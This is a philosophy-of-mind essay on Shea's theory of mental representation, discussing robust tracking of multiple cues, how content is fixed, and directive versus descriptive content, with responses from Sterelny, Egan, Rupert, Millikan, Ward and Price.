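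However, the warblers may have more than one route to rejection. Thorogood and Davies report that the sight of a cuckoo at the pair's own nest was enough to increase rejection when cuckoos parasitised 20% of nests, but not when they parasitised fewer than 5%. Warblers might give the sight of a cuckoo more weight when cuckoos are common. Thorogood and Davies suggest instead that where cuckoos are common, the birds already know that one is about, in which case they could be following the same rule in both situations.

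A similar dispute arises on the output side. Sterelny argues that a vervet monkey's recognition of an eagle is not tied to one response, since the monkey may hide, prepare to fight or merely become more alert. Papineau (2004) notes in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition* that we could instead attribute several finer states to the monkey, such as "eagle close" and "eagle far away", each with its own response. Papineau reports Sterelny's reply that recognising an eagle as such is still not tied to any one response. He accepts this but would prefer a criterion that no redescription could undo. Bridging on the input side has the same weakness, because the number of cues we find depends on how finely we describe the inputs.

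### Why would two be enough?

Shea's flower needs only two cues, but the figures are different with two. Suppose either dim light or cool air is enough to close the flower, and each cue is right 80% of the time, as before. The state is then right in 96% of evenings but only 64% of days. Overall, it matches the time of day 80% of the time and each cue 84% of the time. The second cue has made the plant no more accurate, and its state is still more closely connected with each cue than with evening. Requiring both cues gives the same two overall figures. No way of combining two yes-or-no cues of this kind can do better than 80%, because when they disagree they give equal evidence for day and evening.

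| How the state depends on the cues | Matches evening | Matches any one cue |
|---|---|---|
| One cue | 80% | 100% |
| Two cues, either enough | 80% | 84% |
| Two cues, both needed | 80% | 84% |
| Three cues, majority | 89.6% | 84% |
| Three cues that always err together | 80% | 100% |

A plant with two cues would do better if it could register how dim and how cool it was. Suppose it adds the two readings, and the errors in each follow a bell curve of the same width. Its state would then match evening about 88% of the time, and would match what either reading alone would indicate about 84% of the time. So a system with two cues can also have the three-cue plant's advantage, but only if it uses more than a yes or no from each cue.

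This doesn't refute Shea, who holds that a state's content need not be what it correlates with most strongly. The two-cue state doesn't vary exactly with either cue, and its single link to evening still covers two different causal chains. But if the case for bridging is that a causal explanation leaves out a pattern, that pattern is far easier to see with three cues than with two. Shea gives no separate argument for setting the minimum at two when presenting the definition and applying it to the flower.

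The cockroach shows another problem with a low threshold. Comer, Mara and colleagues (1994), in *Multisensory control of escape in the cockroach Periplaneta americana*, filmed cockroaches with four kinds of predator. Some of these, especially spiders, struck from so close that they usually touched the cockroach before it began to escape. The insect then turned away and ran, much as it does from a puff of wind. Removing its antennae made it less likely to escape from spiders, while removing its cerci made no significant difference. So the standard example of an animal that relies on one cue escapes in response to two clearly different cues, wind and touch. Spurrett warns that pure detection systems may be an idealisation, since some of Sterelny's examples are more flexible than the definition allows.

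The cockroach's escape meets condition (i) if two inputs are enough, but it may not involve any internal state that represents a predator. Comer and colleagues found that escape from touch does not depend on the giant interneurons, the large nerve cells that carry the wind signal. The insect seems to have two separate pathways that produce the same behaviour. They must join somewhere, since both move the same legs, but a state that occurs only where they join may do no more than start the legs moving.

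The number of cues that affect an animal's behaviour is therefore a poor guide to whether it has a bridging state. Condition (i) applies to the outcome of the whole system, whereas bridging requires one internal state that several cues can produce. We have to examine the animal's internal workings to find such a state.

### Does fixed wiring make a difference in kind?

Even if the three-cue plant has such a state, it may seem strange to give that state so much importance. An engineer could build the plant's majority rule from a few switches. Each switch would work just like a detection system, and so would the part that counts how many are on, since it responds only to that number. If no single part represents evening, it is hard to see why combining several parts in a fixed arrangement should produce something that does.

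Shea accepts part of this. Systems vary in how many kinds of input they respond to and in how many ways they can produce their outcomes, so the features that make representation explanatory come in degrees. A very simple system may have states with content even though citing that content adds almost nothing to the causal explanation. Shea can therefore allow that the flower works only slightly differently from a detection system. But Shea cannot treat having representations at all as a matter of degree, since the definition is meant to settle whether a system has them.

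Papineau complains more generally that Sterelny sees sharp breaks in the evolution of cognition where there may be continuity. Other critics attack both ends of Sterelny's scale. Christensen (2009), in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, argues that Sterelny's most advanced kind of representation, which is not tied to controlling any particular behaviour, is found throughout the multicellular animals. Walmsley (2022), in a thesis that defends Sterelny, reports an argument by Kathleen Akins and a co-author that detection systems cannot explain much of even the most basic behaviour. Walmsley thinks neither criticism calls for a major revision, but agrees that Sterelny says little about the gradations between simple and complex control, and adds that the boundary between input and output is sometimes indistinct. This makes it harder to classify systems by counting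 their inputs.

The difference is clearer when a system can change which cues it uses. The list of combinations that close the three-cue flower is fixed, so someone who knew the list could predict when the flower closes without mentioning evening. If the plant could learn that a certain scent also goes with evening, the old list would no longer predict its behaviour. The claim that it closes in the evening would still be roughly right, and would help us predict which new cues the plant would come to use. Thorogood and Davies suggest that alarm calls from neighbours may teach inexperienced warblers to tell cuckoos from other intruders. If so, a young warbler still has to detect cuckoos even as the cues it uses change.

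Shea's definition does not require learning of this kind. Requiring it would exclude the flower and any animal that combines cues innately, however many it combines. If learning is not required, the claim that the flower's fixed rule represents something depends on evening being what its cues have in common.

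## How do stabilisation and robustness together give a state its content?

The flower's closing in the evening is both robust and stabilised, which makes it a task function of the whole plant. We can't tell from this which state inside the plant represents something, or whether that state's content is that evening has come or only that the air is cool. As sex determination suggests, a task function doesn't even guarantee that there is any such state. Shea therefore also requires that the system's internal states stand in some relation to the world that the system can exploit, and that an internal process use those states to carry out the task. Shea calls the result varitel semantics, because both the functions and the exploitable relations come in several varieties.

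### From correlation to content

The relation in most of Shea's examples is correlation, but only correlation of a kind that a system could rely on in new cases. An item *a* being in state F carries exploitable correlational information about an item *b* being in state G if and only if there are regions D and D′ such that, when *a* is in D and *b* is in D′, one of these holds for a univocal reason:

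- P(G*b* | F*a*) > P(G*b*); or
- P(G*b* | F*a*) < P(G*b*).

A region can be a stretch of space and time or a collection, such as all the members of a species. A reason is univocal if it applies throughout the region. Suppose a certain shade of green on meat indicates a harmful bacterium, and the same shade on leaves happens to indicate a plant toxin. Someone who falls ill after eating green meat and then avoids green leaves too is right only by luck, because the two correlations have different causes.

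Many correlations pass this test, so the internal process has to narrow them down. Shea illustrates this with an imaginary robot that moves along a line and recharges at a power source. An internal state *r* varies with the robot's position. Another state, *t*, changes at random until the robot happens to reach the power source, then stays fixed. The robot subtracts *r* from *t*, and the difference controls its wheels. If the power source is 60 centimetres along the line, *t* settles at 60. When the robot is at 20 centimetres, the difference is 40, so the robot moves forward until the difference is zero.

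Internally, the robot only subtracts one quantity from another. But *r* correlates with its position and *t* with the location of the power source, so the difference gives the distance it still has to travel. Shea says that such a process implements an algorithm, meaning that the steps from one state to the next make sense in light of what the states correlate with. If a fault makes *r* ten too high, the robot stops at 50 centimetres and fails to recharge, because *r* misrepresents the robot's position.

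The state *r* correlates with other things too. If a lamp stands at one end of the line, *r* correlates with the brightness of the light on the robot. To select among these correlations, Shea asks which of them directly explain how the system performs its task functions, where this covers both how the outcome was stabilised and how the system achieves it robustly. A component carries *unmediated explanatory information* about a condition if and only if:

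- it carries exploitable correlational information about that condition;
- this correlation helps to explain, by way of an algorithm that the system's components implement, how the system performs its task functions; and
- the explanation does not depend on a further correlation between that condition and another one.

If a component carries unmediated explanatory information about a condition, it represents that condition. Brightness fails this test because it explains the robot's success only if we add that brightness varies with position. Similarly, the state that triggers a frog's tongue correlates with both small dark things and nutritious flying objects. The correlation with small dark things explains how the state helped frogs survive only if we add that such things were usually nutritious. The correlation with nutritious flying objects explains this without any addition, so the state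 represents nutritious flying objects.

The content of *t* remains somewhat indeterminate. The state correlates equally well with the location of a power source and with the location of something worth reaching, and either correlation would explain how the robot manages to recharge. Shea accepts this indeterminacy because he thinks the difference doesn't matter to so simple a system.

### A monkey that chooses the larger collection

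To see how the account applies to a brain, suppose that a monkey learns to pick whichever of two buckets holds more objects, because experimenters reward it for doing so. Picking that bucket becomes a task function, because the rewards stabilise the behaviour and the monkey can do it with many different objects and arm movements. Activity in the monkey's parietal cortex, a region towards the top and back of the brain, varies with the number of objects. On Shea's account, the monkey's brain registers the number on each side, compares the two and directs a reach towards the side with more.

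The activity may also correlate with how much space the objects take up, but it represents number, because the experimenters rewarded the monkey for choosing the larger number. Space explains the rewards only if we add that more objects usually take up more space.

Now suppose there are five objects on the left and six on the right. If the monkey's brain represents five and six, the monkey reaches right and gets the reward because both states are correct. If the state for the left bucket is the one that normally goes with seven objects, the monkey reaches left and gets nothing because that state is incorrect. Shea regards explaining success by correct representation and failure by misrepresentation as characteristic of representational explanation, and designed the theory to show why this works.

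The pattern has exceptions. With five objects on the left and ten on the right, a state that represents seven on the left is incorrect, but the monkey still chooses correctly. Errors matter most when the numbers are close relative to their size, which fits the finding that animals and people compare five with ten more accurately than they compare five with six or fifteen with twenty. As an invented example, suppose that the number represented on each side follows a bell curve around the true number, with a standard deviation of 15% of that number, and that the errors on the two sides are independent. The monkey would choose correctly about 80% of the time between five and six, 91% between fifteen and twenty, and over 99% between five and ten.

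Halving the errors would raise the figure for five and six from 80% to 96%. This suggests a way to investigate content, which Shea calls the evidential test. The best candidate for a state's content is the condition whose correlation with the state would most improve the system's performance if strengthened and most harm it if weakened. A closer correlation with the space the objects take up would help the monkey less, because space is an imperfect guide to number. Shea treats the test as fallible evidence about content and leaves it out of the definition of content.

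A system can exploit structural correspondence as well as correlation. In a structural correspondence, a relation among internal states mirrors a relation among things in the world. The rat's place cells, the hippocampal cells that fire at particular places, also tend to activate one another when their places are close together. When the rat is resting, they fire in sequences that match routes it could take. Shea supposes, in line with current evidence, that the rat plans by running through several sequences and following the shortest one that ends at food. If so, it relies on a correspondence between one cell's activating another and one place's being near another. Structural correspondences are easy to find, since with a suitable mapping even the pebbles on a parade ground correspond to the towns of India. Shea therefore counts only those where the system's processing is sensitive to the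 relation among its states and the relation in the world matters to the system's tasks. If the correspondence also directly explains how the rat gets to the food, then one cell's activating another represents that the two places are close together.

### Why these ingredients?

Shea defends his conditions against the possible suspicion that he chose so many of them to give the right answers. He argues that stabilisation, robustness and internal states that track the world form a natural cluster, meaning that they tend to occur together for a reason. Natural selection can make a useful outcome more robust by adding further ways to produce it, and learning can do the same within a single life. A system rarely produces an outcome robustly by accident, so a robust outcome usually has a history of selection or learning. Systems often achieve this robustness by using internal states to track the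 relevant conditions.

The cluster makes representation a useful category because finding some of its features supports inferences to the rest. We can infer almost nothing else about a thing from learning that it is a physical object weighing under ten kilograms. But if we learn that a monkey reliably picks the larger collection and that rewards taught it to, we can expect to find states in its brain that track number, and predict that disturbing them will lead to bad choices. We might also look for mechanisms that combine different sources of information about number. These inferences can fail, as they do for sex determination. Shea still requires all three features for content of this kind, so that anyone who attributes it can rely on the whole cluster.

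I think this is a good reason to have a word for systems with all three features. But Shea uses general biological reasoning and selected cases to support the claim that the features cluster, and doesn't estimate how often a system has some of them without the others. Calder and Lee raise a related doubt in their review of Shea's book. Shea argues that representations are real because positing them improves our explanations, and Calder and Lee would like to hear more about when that kind of inference is good. They remain "somewhat unconvinced" that the theory on its own establishes that representations are real.

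### Do history and robustness do separate jobs?

If a theory requires both robustness and stabilisation, each should contribute something that the other doesn't. Sánchez argues in *Robustness, exploitable relations and history* that Shea's theory fails this requirement however we read "robust". On a weak reading, any behaviour that natural selection has stabilised is robust, so robustness adds nothing to stabilisation. Shea seems to encourage this reading by describing even a bacterium's escape from harmful chemicals as robust. On a strong reading, a robust system has at least two ways of detecting the same distal condition, as the two-cue flower does. We can establish that the flower is robust in this sense by examining how it works now. If that is enough to show that its behaviour calls for a representational explanation, its history of stabilisation adds nothing.

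Shea replied to Sánchez in correspondence that robustness and stabilisation are distinct concepts connected by laws of nature, and that robustness comes in degrees. Sánchez answers that Shea still has to distinguish robust systems from non-robust ones. Moreover, even if every robust system were a product of natural selection, we could recognise one without knowing anything about how it evolved.

Both answers seem right, but they don't show that history contributes nothing on the strong reading. The example of Catcher and Misser suggests that history sets the standard of success, while robustness ensures that there is a distal pattern for the explanation to capture. Although these roles are separate, Shea can say that explaining success by correct representation requires both.

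Sánchez similarly objects to how the theory assigns particular contents. Shea imagines people who earn money by pressing buttons to report how many objects they see, and by moving a slider to report how many tones they hear. Because the same state in their parietal cortex serves both tasks, Shea concludes that it represents number in general, rather than the number of objects on some occasions and the number of tones on others. Sánchez points out that Shea doesn't use the history of rewards to reach this conclusion. In another of Sánchez's examples, a swamp system has a state that correlates both with apples and with red, round objects. Rewarding its catches makes it a catcher of "red spherical objects or apples", rather than specifically of one or the other.

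History could settle the apple case if the catches were rewarding because apples are edible. Being red and round would then explain the reward only through its link with apples. But Sánchez is right about the tones. People would earn the same money whichever content their states had, so only the organisation of their brains can determine which content that is. This is a problem for Shea only if history has to determine every detail of content, but the definition of unmediated explanatory information lets the algorithm determine some of them.

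### Is content only a gloss?

Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, accepts most of Shea's account of how organisms succeed but denies that it explains content. The frog's state correlates objectively with flies, with small dark moving things and with nutritious flying objects. Egan sees nothing in the world that makes one of these correlations unmediated. An explanation that mentions nutrition is simpler and clearer only because we have already described the frog's task as getting nutrients. A preference for clear explanations is a fact about theorists, so a theory that relies on it to choose the content has not shown how content arises from non-mental facts alone.

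Shea anticipates this worry in his book. He holds that facts about causal explanation are objective, and that content depends on which correlations figure in a causal explanation of stabilisation and robustness, whether or not anyone ever gives that explanation. If causal explanation turned out to depend on our interests, content would too, but so would the findings of every other science. Egan replies that this doesn't help, because too many objective correlations are available.

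The evidential test suggests that there is an objective difference between the two candidate contents, food and small dark things. If the frog's state correlated more closely with food, the frog would waste fewer snaps and eat better. If it correlated more closely with small dark things, the frog would gain less, because it would still snap at specks of dirt. But this difference favours food only because we are asking how frogs get fed. Egan cites Karen Neander's work on toads, which starts from what certain brain cells respond to. Those cells respond to moving, wormlike things, edible or not, and Neander takes that to be the content. So Egan seems right that the content we assign depends on what we set out to explain, but wrong that nothing objective favours one answer once we have decided what to explain. Shea can add that getting fed is not an arbitrary thing to explain, because selection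 stabilised that outcome.

Egan also argues that we could drop content altogether. Shea's main reason for talking about content is bridging. Egan agrees that a list of the separate causal chains would miss the link between an internal state and a distal condition, but thinks we can describe this link by saying that the state correlates with the condition. For Egan, saying that the state represents the condition is a "gloss", a convenient shorthand for some of the facts in Shea's cluster. Egan accepts that the internal states are real and explanatory, and is willing to call them representations as long as we remember that their content belongs to the gloss.

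Shea distinguishes two ways of doing without the word "representation". One is to explain behaviour using correlation, function and the other ingredients separately. Shea objects that these explanations would be more complicated and would miss that the ingredients tend to occur together. The other is to recognise that the ingredients cluster but refuse to call the cluster representation. Shea replies that this concedes everything the theory needs and leaves only a dispute about a label. Egan denies that the dispute is merely verbal, because the cluster can explain success and failure without appeal to content.

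It is hard to see much difference between the two views here. To explain without content why a frog snapped at a speck of dirt, we would say that its state occurred without the condition whose presence explained how snapping fed frogs in the past. For Shea, that is what it is for the state to misrepresent, so if the longer description explains the failure, misrepresentation does too. The remaining dispute is over whether the facts single out one condition as the right one to mention, which returns us to Egan's objection about unmediated explanation. On either view, "the frog's state represents food" is informative only if the underlying facts about correlation and function hold.

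### Behaviour that neither succeeds nor fails

Both Shea and Egan talk about explaining success. Rupert (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science: Content without Function*, objects that cognitive science has no special concern with success. Meteorologists explain hurricanes and sunny days without explaining why hurricanes are bad. Likewise, Rupert argues, cognitive scientists explain why behaviour departs from the null hypothesis, the assumption that the things they measure are unrelated. When someone reads a page and later answers questions about it, their answers correlate with the text, and cognitive scientists try to find the processes responsible, whether or not we think the answers are good.

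Much of the behaviour that cognitive scientists study is also hard to classify as success or failure. In a typical priming experiment, someone who has seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it becomes more likely to write "lamp" when listing furniture. People refuse to eat fudge shaped like faeces even though they know it is fudge. Some patients believe they are dead, while others have delusions of grandeur. Explanations of all these cases are likely to mention representations. Rupert argues that the person's own goals can't serve as the standard of success, because goals have content too, and content is what needs explaining. Biological goals such as finding food don't help much either, because they have no clear connection to behaviour such as doodling on a notebook.

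In a 2022 reply to critics, Shea counts Rupert's charge that the book takes an "overly narrow" view of the cognitive sciences among the most critical objections to it. Shea restricts the theory to states below the level of conscious thought, which might exclude the delusions but probably not the priming. Rupert rejects the restriction in any case, arguing that cognitive scientists put both kinds of state into the same models.

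A better reply would be that success is needed to give a state its content, but not every time the state is used. If a state came to represent the word "stamp" because it helped someone read, it could keep that content when it later nudges them towards "lamp". Rupert thinks Shea's own principles rule this out, because Shea guarantees that a state keeps its content only where the system processes it in the same way. But Shea allows the state that represents number to lead to button presses in one task and slider movements in another without changing its content. So different results don't by themselves imply different contents, and Shea seems able to give this reply, at least for states that are also used in some successful task.

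Rupert would rather treat a state's history as one variable among many in a statistical model. For example, researchers could ask how well the past correlation between a brain state and Pat's presence predicts whether someone greets Pat today. Such a model would cover every kind of behaviour, and Rupert allows that the causes of robust behaviour might still give states their content in roughly the way Shea describes. But a model that predicts greetings doesn't by itself imply that greeting a stranger as Pat is a mistake, so it would need a further account of error.

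## When does a state describe the world, and when does it direct action?

The recharging robot's state *r* represents its position. It is less obvious what kind of content its other state, *t*, has once *t* settles at 60. The content might be that the power source is at 60 centimetres, or it might be an instruction to go there.

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, explains the difference with a grocery list, an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. What is written on the list doesn't determine whether it describes or directs, because someone can use the same list either way. When someone uses it as an inventory of what is in the bag, it has descriptive content, which is correct or incorrect depending on how the world is. If the list and the bag don't match, the list is wrong. The list has directive content when someone shops from it, and that content is satisfied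 or unsatisfied depending on whether the shopper brings something about. A mismatch then means that the bag has the wrong things in it.

Internal states caused by a system's inputs often describe the world, and those that cause its outputs often direct action. For example, objects in front of a monkey cause the state that represents their number, and a motor command, a pattern of brain activity that sets muscles moving, causes the monkey's reach. But most states inside an animal have both kinds of connection, so these connections don't always show which one a state does. The command to reach also depends on what the monkey has seen, and the state that represents number also affects where it reaches.

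Shea adds that a descriptive state can represent something that did not cause it. For example, a cell in a frog's eye might respond to patches of light that attract flies. The cell would fire before the flies arrived, so the flies could not have caused it to fire, but its firing could still represent where they would be.

### Producing a condition or relying on it

Shea instead asks what part the represented condition plays in explaining how the system performs its task functions. Suppose that an internal state R carries unmediated explanatory information about a condition C. Then:

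- R has the directive content "produce C" if R's producing C is part of an unmediated explanation of how the system performs its task functions.
- R has the descriptive content "C obtains" if C's obtaining when R occurs is part of such an explanation, and the explanation does not go through R's producing C.

Informally, a directive state would be pointless if its condition already held, whereas a descriptive state is useful only because its condition does hold, or probably will by the time the system acts.

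The second definition needs its last clause because a directive state makes its own condition more likely. If a state with the content "get sugar" succeeds, the animal gets sugar, and getting sugar helps explain why the behaviour was stabilised. Without the clause, every successful directive state would also count as a description of its own success.

Shea treats the target in a mechanism like the robot's as directive. The robot recharges because it ends up at 60 centimetres, and *t* helps bring that about. But it also recharges because the power source is at 60 centimetres, and *t* did not cause that. By the second definition, *t* seems to have descriptive content as well.

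A state that directs action can correlate with the input without also describing it. In one experiment that Shea discusses, monkeys earned rewards by choosing left or right, sometimes according to the colour of a display and sometimes according to its motion. The brain state that drove the choice also correlated with the display, but only with a disjunction such as "mostly red or mostly moving left". Other states in the same system correlated more closely with the colour, the motion and which of the two mattered. On Shea's account, the state that drove the choice directs action but doesn't describe the display, because the disjunction adds nothing to the explanation of how the monkeys succeeded.

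### The command to raise an arm

When someone holds an arm out, muscles in their legs and pelvis tense to keep the shift in weight from unbalancing them. These muscles tense before any sensory feedback from the arm's movement could arrive, because the systems that control them respond to the motor command that raises the arm. Neuroscientists call this use of a motor command corollary discharge.

The command has directive content because its role in what the person is doing is to raise the arm. Shea argues that it also has the descriptive content that the arm will soon be up. Tensing the legs keeps the person upright only if the arm goes up, and would otherwise tip them the other way.

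Shea argues that the last clause of the second definition doesn't rule this out, even though the command produces the raised arm, because the balancing doesn't depend on its doing so. The balancing would work just as well if the command were only a sign that something else was about to raise the arm. We can turn this reply into a test by imagining a state that occurs at the same times as the original but can't bring its condition about. If such a state replaced the arm command, it would still help the person to balance, but if it replaced "get sugar", the animal would not get any sugar.

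Suppose someone holds the person's arm down. The command is then unsatisfied, because the arm does not go up. It is also incorrect, because the legs brace for a shift in weight that never comes.

Shea doesn't think that reusing a motor command always gives it a second content. On one common model of movement control, the brain uses a copy of the command to estimate where the body will end up. It then compares this estimate with the target and adjusts the command before any sensory feedback arrives. The command only directs action, because the estimate is a separate state that describes where the body will be. This case is close to the balancing case. The systems that tense the legs also have to convert a command for the arm into commands for other muscles, and it may be hard to say whether they use a separate state that describes the arm.

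A state can also describe at one time and direct at another. Shea imagines a rat following a route it has planned. The place cell for the next place on the route would become active as a target, and the rat would move to reduce the difference between that cell's activity and the activity for its current place. The cell would then direct the rat to that place, although at other times it describes the rat as being there.

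### Pushmi-pullyu representations

Millikan calls a representation that both describes and directs a "pushmi-pullyu", after a two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. One of her examples is the call a hen makes when she finds food. The call helps feed the hen's chicks by bringing them to her, so its directive content is roughly "come here and eat". This works only if there is food where she is, so the call's descriptive content is that there is food here now.

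The honeybee's dance is similar. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances in a figure of eight that varies with the nectar's distance and direction. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, illustrates the dance's contents with made-up distances. One dance describes nectar as 800 metres away in the direction of the sun, and directs other bees to fly that far towards the sun and gather it. Shea's definitions give the same result, because natural selection stabilised the dance through its close correlation with both where the nectar is and where the bees then fly.

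Millikan argues that a pushmi-pullyu representation is more primitive than either a pure description or a pure directive, and is not just the two added together. An animal can use a pure description only by combining it with a goal, and a pure directive only by combining it with facts, so it must be capable of at least a simple inference about what to do. A chick needs no such inference to respond to a hen's food call, because the call leads it directly to the food the hen has found. Millikan cites evidence that a bee responds to a dance by marking the nectar's location on a kind of inner map. She argues that even this mark is a pushmi-pullyu representation if the bee only ever uses it to fly to the nectar.

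She thinks that human intentions probably belong to this class too. Someone who intends to go out this evening has a state that will make them go, and they can rely on it when planning the rest of the day. A separate belief that they will be out would duplicate what the brain already has. Like the arm command, the intention describes and directs the same thing, whereas the hen's call describes one thing and directs another.

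Artiga objects that Millikan's theory turns every representation into a pushmi-pullyu, a state that both describes and directs. On that theory, a state has directive content if its function is to guide the systems that use it to produce a certain effect. But any representation has to lead its users to do something. In Millikan's example, a belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet might help someone keep dry or work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella. If the belief's function is to help produce one or other of these results, it seems to direct the person to do so, but we wanted to say that it only describes.

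Shea thinks his theory avoids this problem. A long disjunction of possible results is a poor explanation of how a system succeeds, and no plausible algorithm would have a step that represented it. Such a disjunction would also give many quite different states the same directive content. The reply seems right, but it depends on Shea's requirement that a state's content explain how the system performs its tasks. A theory that bases content only on the effects a state has the function of producing can't use this reply so easily.

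### When is a directive state only a trigger?

Shea's definitions sort states that already meet his conditions for having content. Ward asks what a directive state has to do to count as a representation at all, which is the job description challenge applied to states that shape behaviour. Her worry is about triggers, the counterparts of receptors. The heart's contractions reliably distribute oxygen and nutrients around the body, but it would be strange to say that they command the blood to distribute them. A spinal motoneuron is a nerve cell that runs from the spinal cord to a muscle. When it fires, the muscle tends to contract, and calling the firing a command to contract adds nothing to that description.

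Ward compares these with a state that leads a monkey to grasp an object. The state is in the premotor cortex, a brain region involved in preparing movements. The monkey may use different fingers or start with its hand in a different position, and it can adjust if the object is slippery or awkwardly shaped. An explanation that mentioned only one of these movements would miss what the state contributes. Saying that the state represents grasping explains how the monkey grasps things despite this variation. Similarly, someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden, depending on the time of day and how much cash they have.

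Ward concludes that a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and can do so through different behaviours. A contribution is specific, roughly, if small changes to the state produce small changes in the outcome. This requirement excludes states of the cerebellum that help people keep their balance while throwing a ball. They contribute to nearly every other action too, so they do not represent throwing.

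Because the test uses the word "can", a state that has always produced grasping in the same way still qualifies if it would produce grasping with different fingers after an injury, or along a different path if something blocked the arm. The motoneuron fails the test because it can make its muscle contract in only one way, by releasing a chemical where it meets the muscle. The heart likewise has only one way to circulate nutrients.

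This amounts to requiring bridging on the output side, since every directive representation has to link several behaviours to one outcome.

### Different goals or different means?

Ward compares her view with Carolyn Price's, whose *Functions in Mind* (2001) is the source of the heart example. Price also thinks that directive content has to help explain behaviour, in particular by showing why the behaviour was appropriate. On one reading, Price ascribes directive content when a system selects movements that serve different functions on different occasions. People raise an arm to wave or to shield their eyes from the sun, so we can't explain why someone raised an arm by citing the function of arm-raising. We have to mention their goal at the time. The movement of blood always has the same function, so we don't need to give the heart a goal.

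Ward objects that this ignores how the system works inside. A bacterium may use its flagellum, a whip-like tail, to escape danger, find food or move towards light, so the same movement serves different functions no matter how simple the bacterium's internal workings are.

Another reading avoids the objection by adding that a different internal state must prompt the movement on each occasion. The same flying movements could take a bee to either of two places, depending on the wind, and a different dance prompts them in each case. Ward agrees that the dances direct the bee's action, but for the reverse reason. The same dance can lead to different movements in different winds, whichever are needed to reach one place.

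Price and Ward disagree about an animal whose navigation system only takes it back to its birthplace to mate. Price holds that there is no goal for this system to represent, since its movements always have the same function. Ward thinks it could represent one, for example if a single state made the animal swim home when it was in water and fly home when it was in the air. Ward seems right, because we still need to explain how the animal gets home from different places, even if home is its only destination.

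### What counts as a different behaviour?

Ward's test depends on how we count behaviours, just as Shea's depends on how we count inputs. A motoneuron meets its muscle at many junctions, and we could count the chemical release at each junction as a different behaviour. We could also count the heart's beating at 80 and at 90 beats a minute as different behaviours. Both cases would then pass Ward's test.

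Ward sketches two replies. The first is that researchers' purposes determine which differences matter, and hardly anyone studying movement cares which junctions released the chemical. But a state could then be a representation for one investigator and not for another. The second is to count two behaviours as different only if the system that uses the representation treats them differently. Ward admits that this reply may be circular, or may only replace the problem with a similar one.

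A better test might be whether the differences between the behaviours compensate for differences in the circumstances. A monkey needs a different grip for a slippery object, but the muscle doesn't need the chemical at different junctions on different occasions. The heart is a harder case because a running animal does need a faster heartbeat, but each contraction does the same thing however soon the next one follows. If anything here directs action, it is whatever sets the heart's rate.

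A different objection comes from work on signalling games, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced. In these games, a sender observes the world and sends a signal, and a receiver acts on the signal. On a common view, the signal has directive content if the receiver always responds in the same way, and descriptive content if the receiver has to work out what to do. On Kevin Zollman's version, directive signals carry more information about what the receiver does, and descriptive signals carry more about the state of the world. Both versions associate directive content with a tight link to behaviour, which is the opposite of what Ward requires.

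Ward answers that these theories only classify signals already assumed to be representations. A tight link to behaviour can't make something a representation, because a heartbeat has one. She also suggests that the tight link may be to an outcome rather than to a particular behaviour. Soldiers ordered to "attack by sea" will do so, but how they do it depends on the weather and the enemy. Shea separately objects to Zollman's measure of such links. The command to raise an arm is linked much more closely to the arm than to anything in the surroundings, so the measure would class it as directive and miss the descriptive content that the balancing systems rely on.

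Neuroscientists often say that a brain area represents a motor command or a goal without asking whether the area can produce its effect in more than one way. If Ward is right, many of these claims are mistaken. She accepts that her view is "quite revisionary" and counts this in its favour. Scientists are often unsure when to call brain activity a representation, and she thinks they need clear criteria, even if these make directive content much rarer.

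### Where Ward and Shea disagree

The table compares what the two accounts seem to imply. It covers only directive content, so a trigger may still describe something.

| Internal state or signal | Shea's definitions | Ward's condition |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction of the heart | No directive content | Trigger |
| Firing of a spinal motoneuron | Possibly "contract this muscle" | Trigger |
| Motor command that can produce only one movement | "Make this movement" | Trigger |
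| Premotor state for grasping | "Grasp" | "Grasp" |
| Honeybee dance | "Fly to this place" | "Fly to this place" |
| Evening state in the two-cue flower | "Close" | Trigger, if there is only one way to close |

Shea says that processes inside the flower may both represent the time of day and direct the flower to open or close. On Ward's account, the same state might describe the evening but only trigger the closing. Similarly, a fixed motor command could trigger an arm movement and also describe that movement to the systems that control balance.

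The two accounts disagree because Shea requires flexibility of the whole system, whereas Ward requires it of the individual state. For Shea, the system must produce its outcome in a range of conditions. A monkey can do this by using many different motor commands, each of which produces a single movement. For Ward, the state that selects among these commands may be a representation, but the commands themselves are not. Shea interprets Price as holding a view much like Ward's, and objects that a representational explanation of behaviour would then leave out the important role of motor commands.

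Shea's objection is persuasive when the brain has to calculate the command. Suppose a monkey's hand is 20 centimetres to the left of a grape. The command "move 20 centimetres to the right" makes sense given where the hand and the grape are, just as the robot's subtraction makes sense given its position and its target. If we said only that the command caused a movement, we would not explain why it was the right command to send.

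The case for the motoneuron is weaker because the motoneuron only passes on the result of such a calculation. Saying it told the muscle to contract explains no more than saying it made the muscle contract. Shea could agree if he took the algorithm to end before the motoneuron fires, but his definitions leave open where the algorithm ends.

### Do desires need several cues?

Ward's condition concerns the range of behaviours a state can produce. It leaves open whether a directive state, such as a desire, should also respond to several cues. Sterelny holds that unreliable cues favour robust tracking and eventually something like belief, but he argues that the same reasoning mostly doesn't apply to motivation.

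As Spurrett explains Sterelny's argument, an animal's surroundings may contain other organisms that benefit from misleading it, but the parts of its own body all benefit from its success. The physical side effects of running short of water can become a signal of thirst, and selection should make this signal clearer over time, so that a simple drive can rely on it. If drives conflict, a built-in ranking can determine which one the animal acts on. Sterelny distinguishes drives from preferences, which involve representing an outcome in the outside world. He thinks that preferences evolved in only a few species and that even human behaviour depends on them only partly.

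Spurrett replies that signals inside the body can be unclear even without deception. Artificial sweeteners set off receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. Salt receptors respond differently depending on how much sodium is already in the body. The body measures temperature with several types of receptor, spread unevenly over the skin. The nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one and the cheeks have about four, while the lips have almost no cold receptors. An animal has to combine these signals before it can tell whether to look for somewhere warmer. More receptors would help, but building and running them takes resources.

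In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett (2018) also questions whether the parts of a body share interests. Genes in the same individual can have conflicting interests, and most large organisms contain smaller ones that might benefit from manipulating their host's signals.

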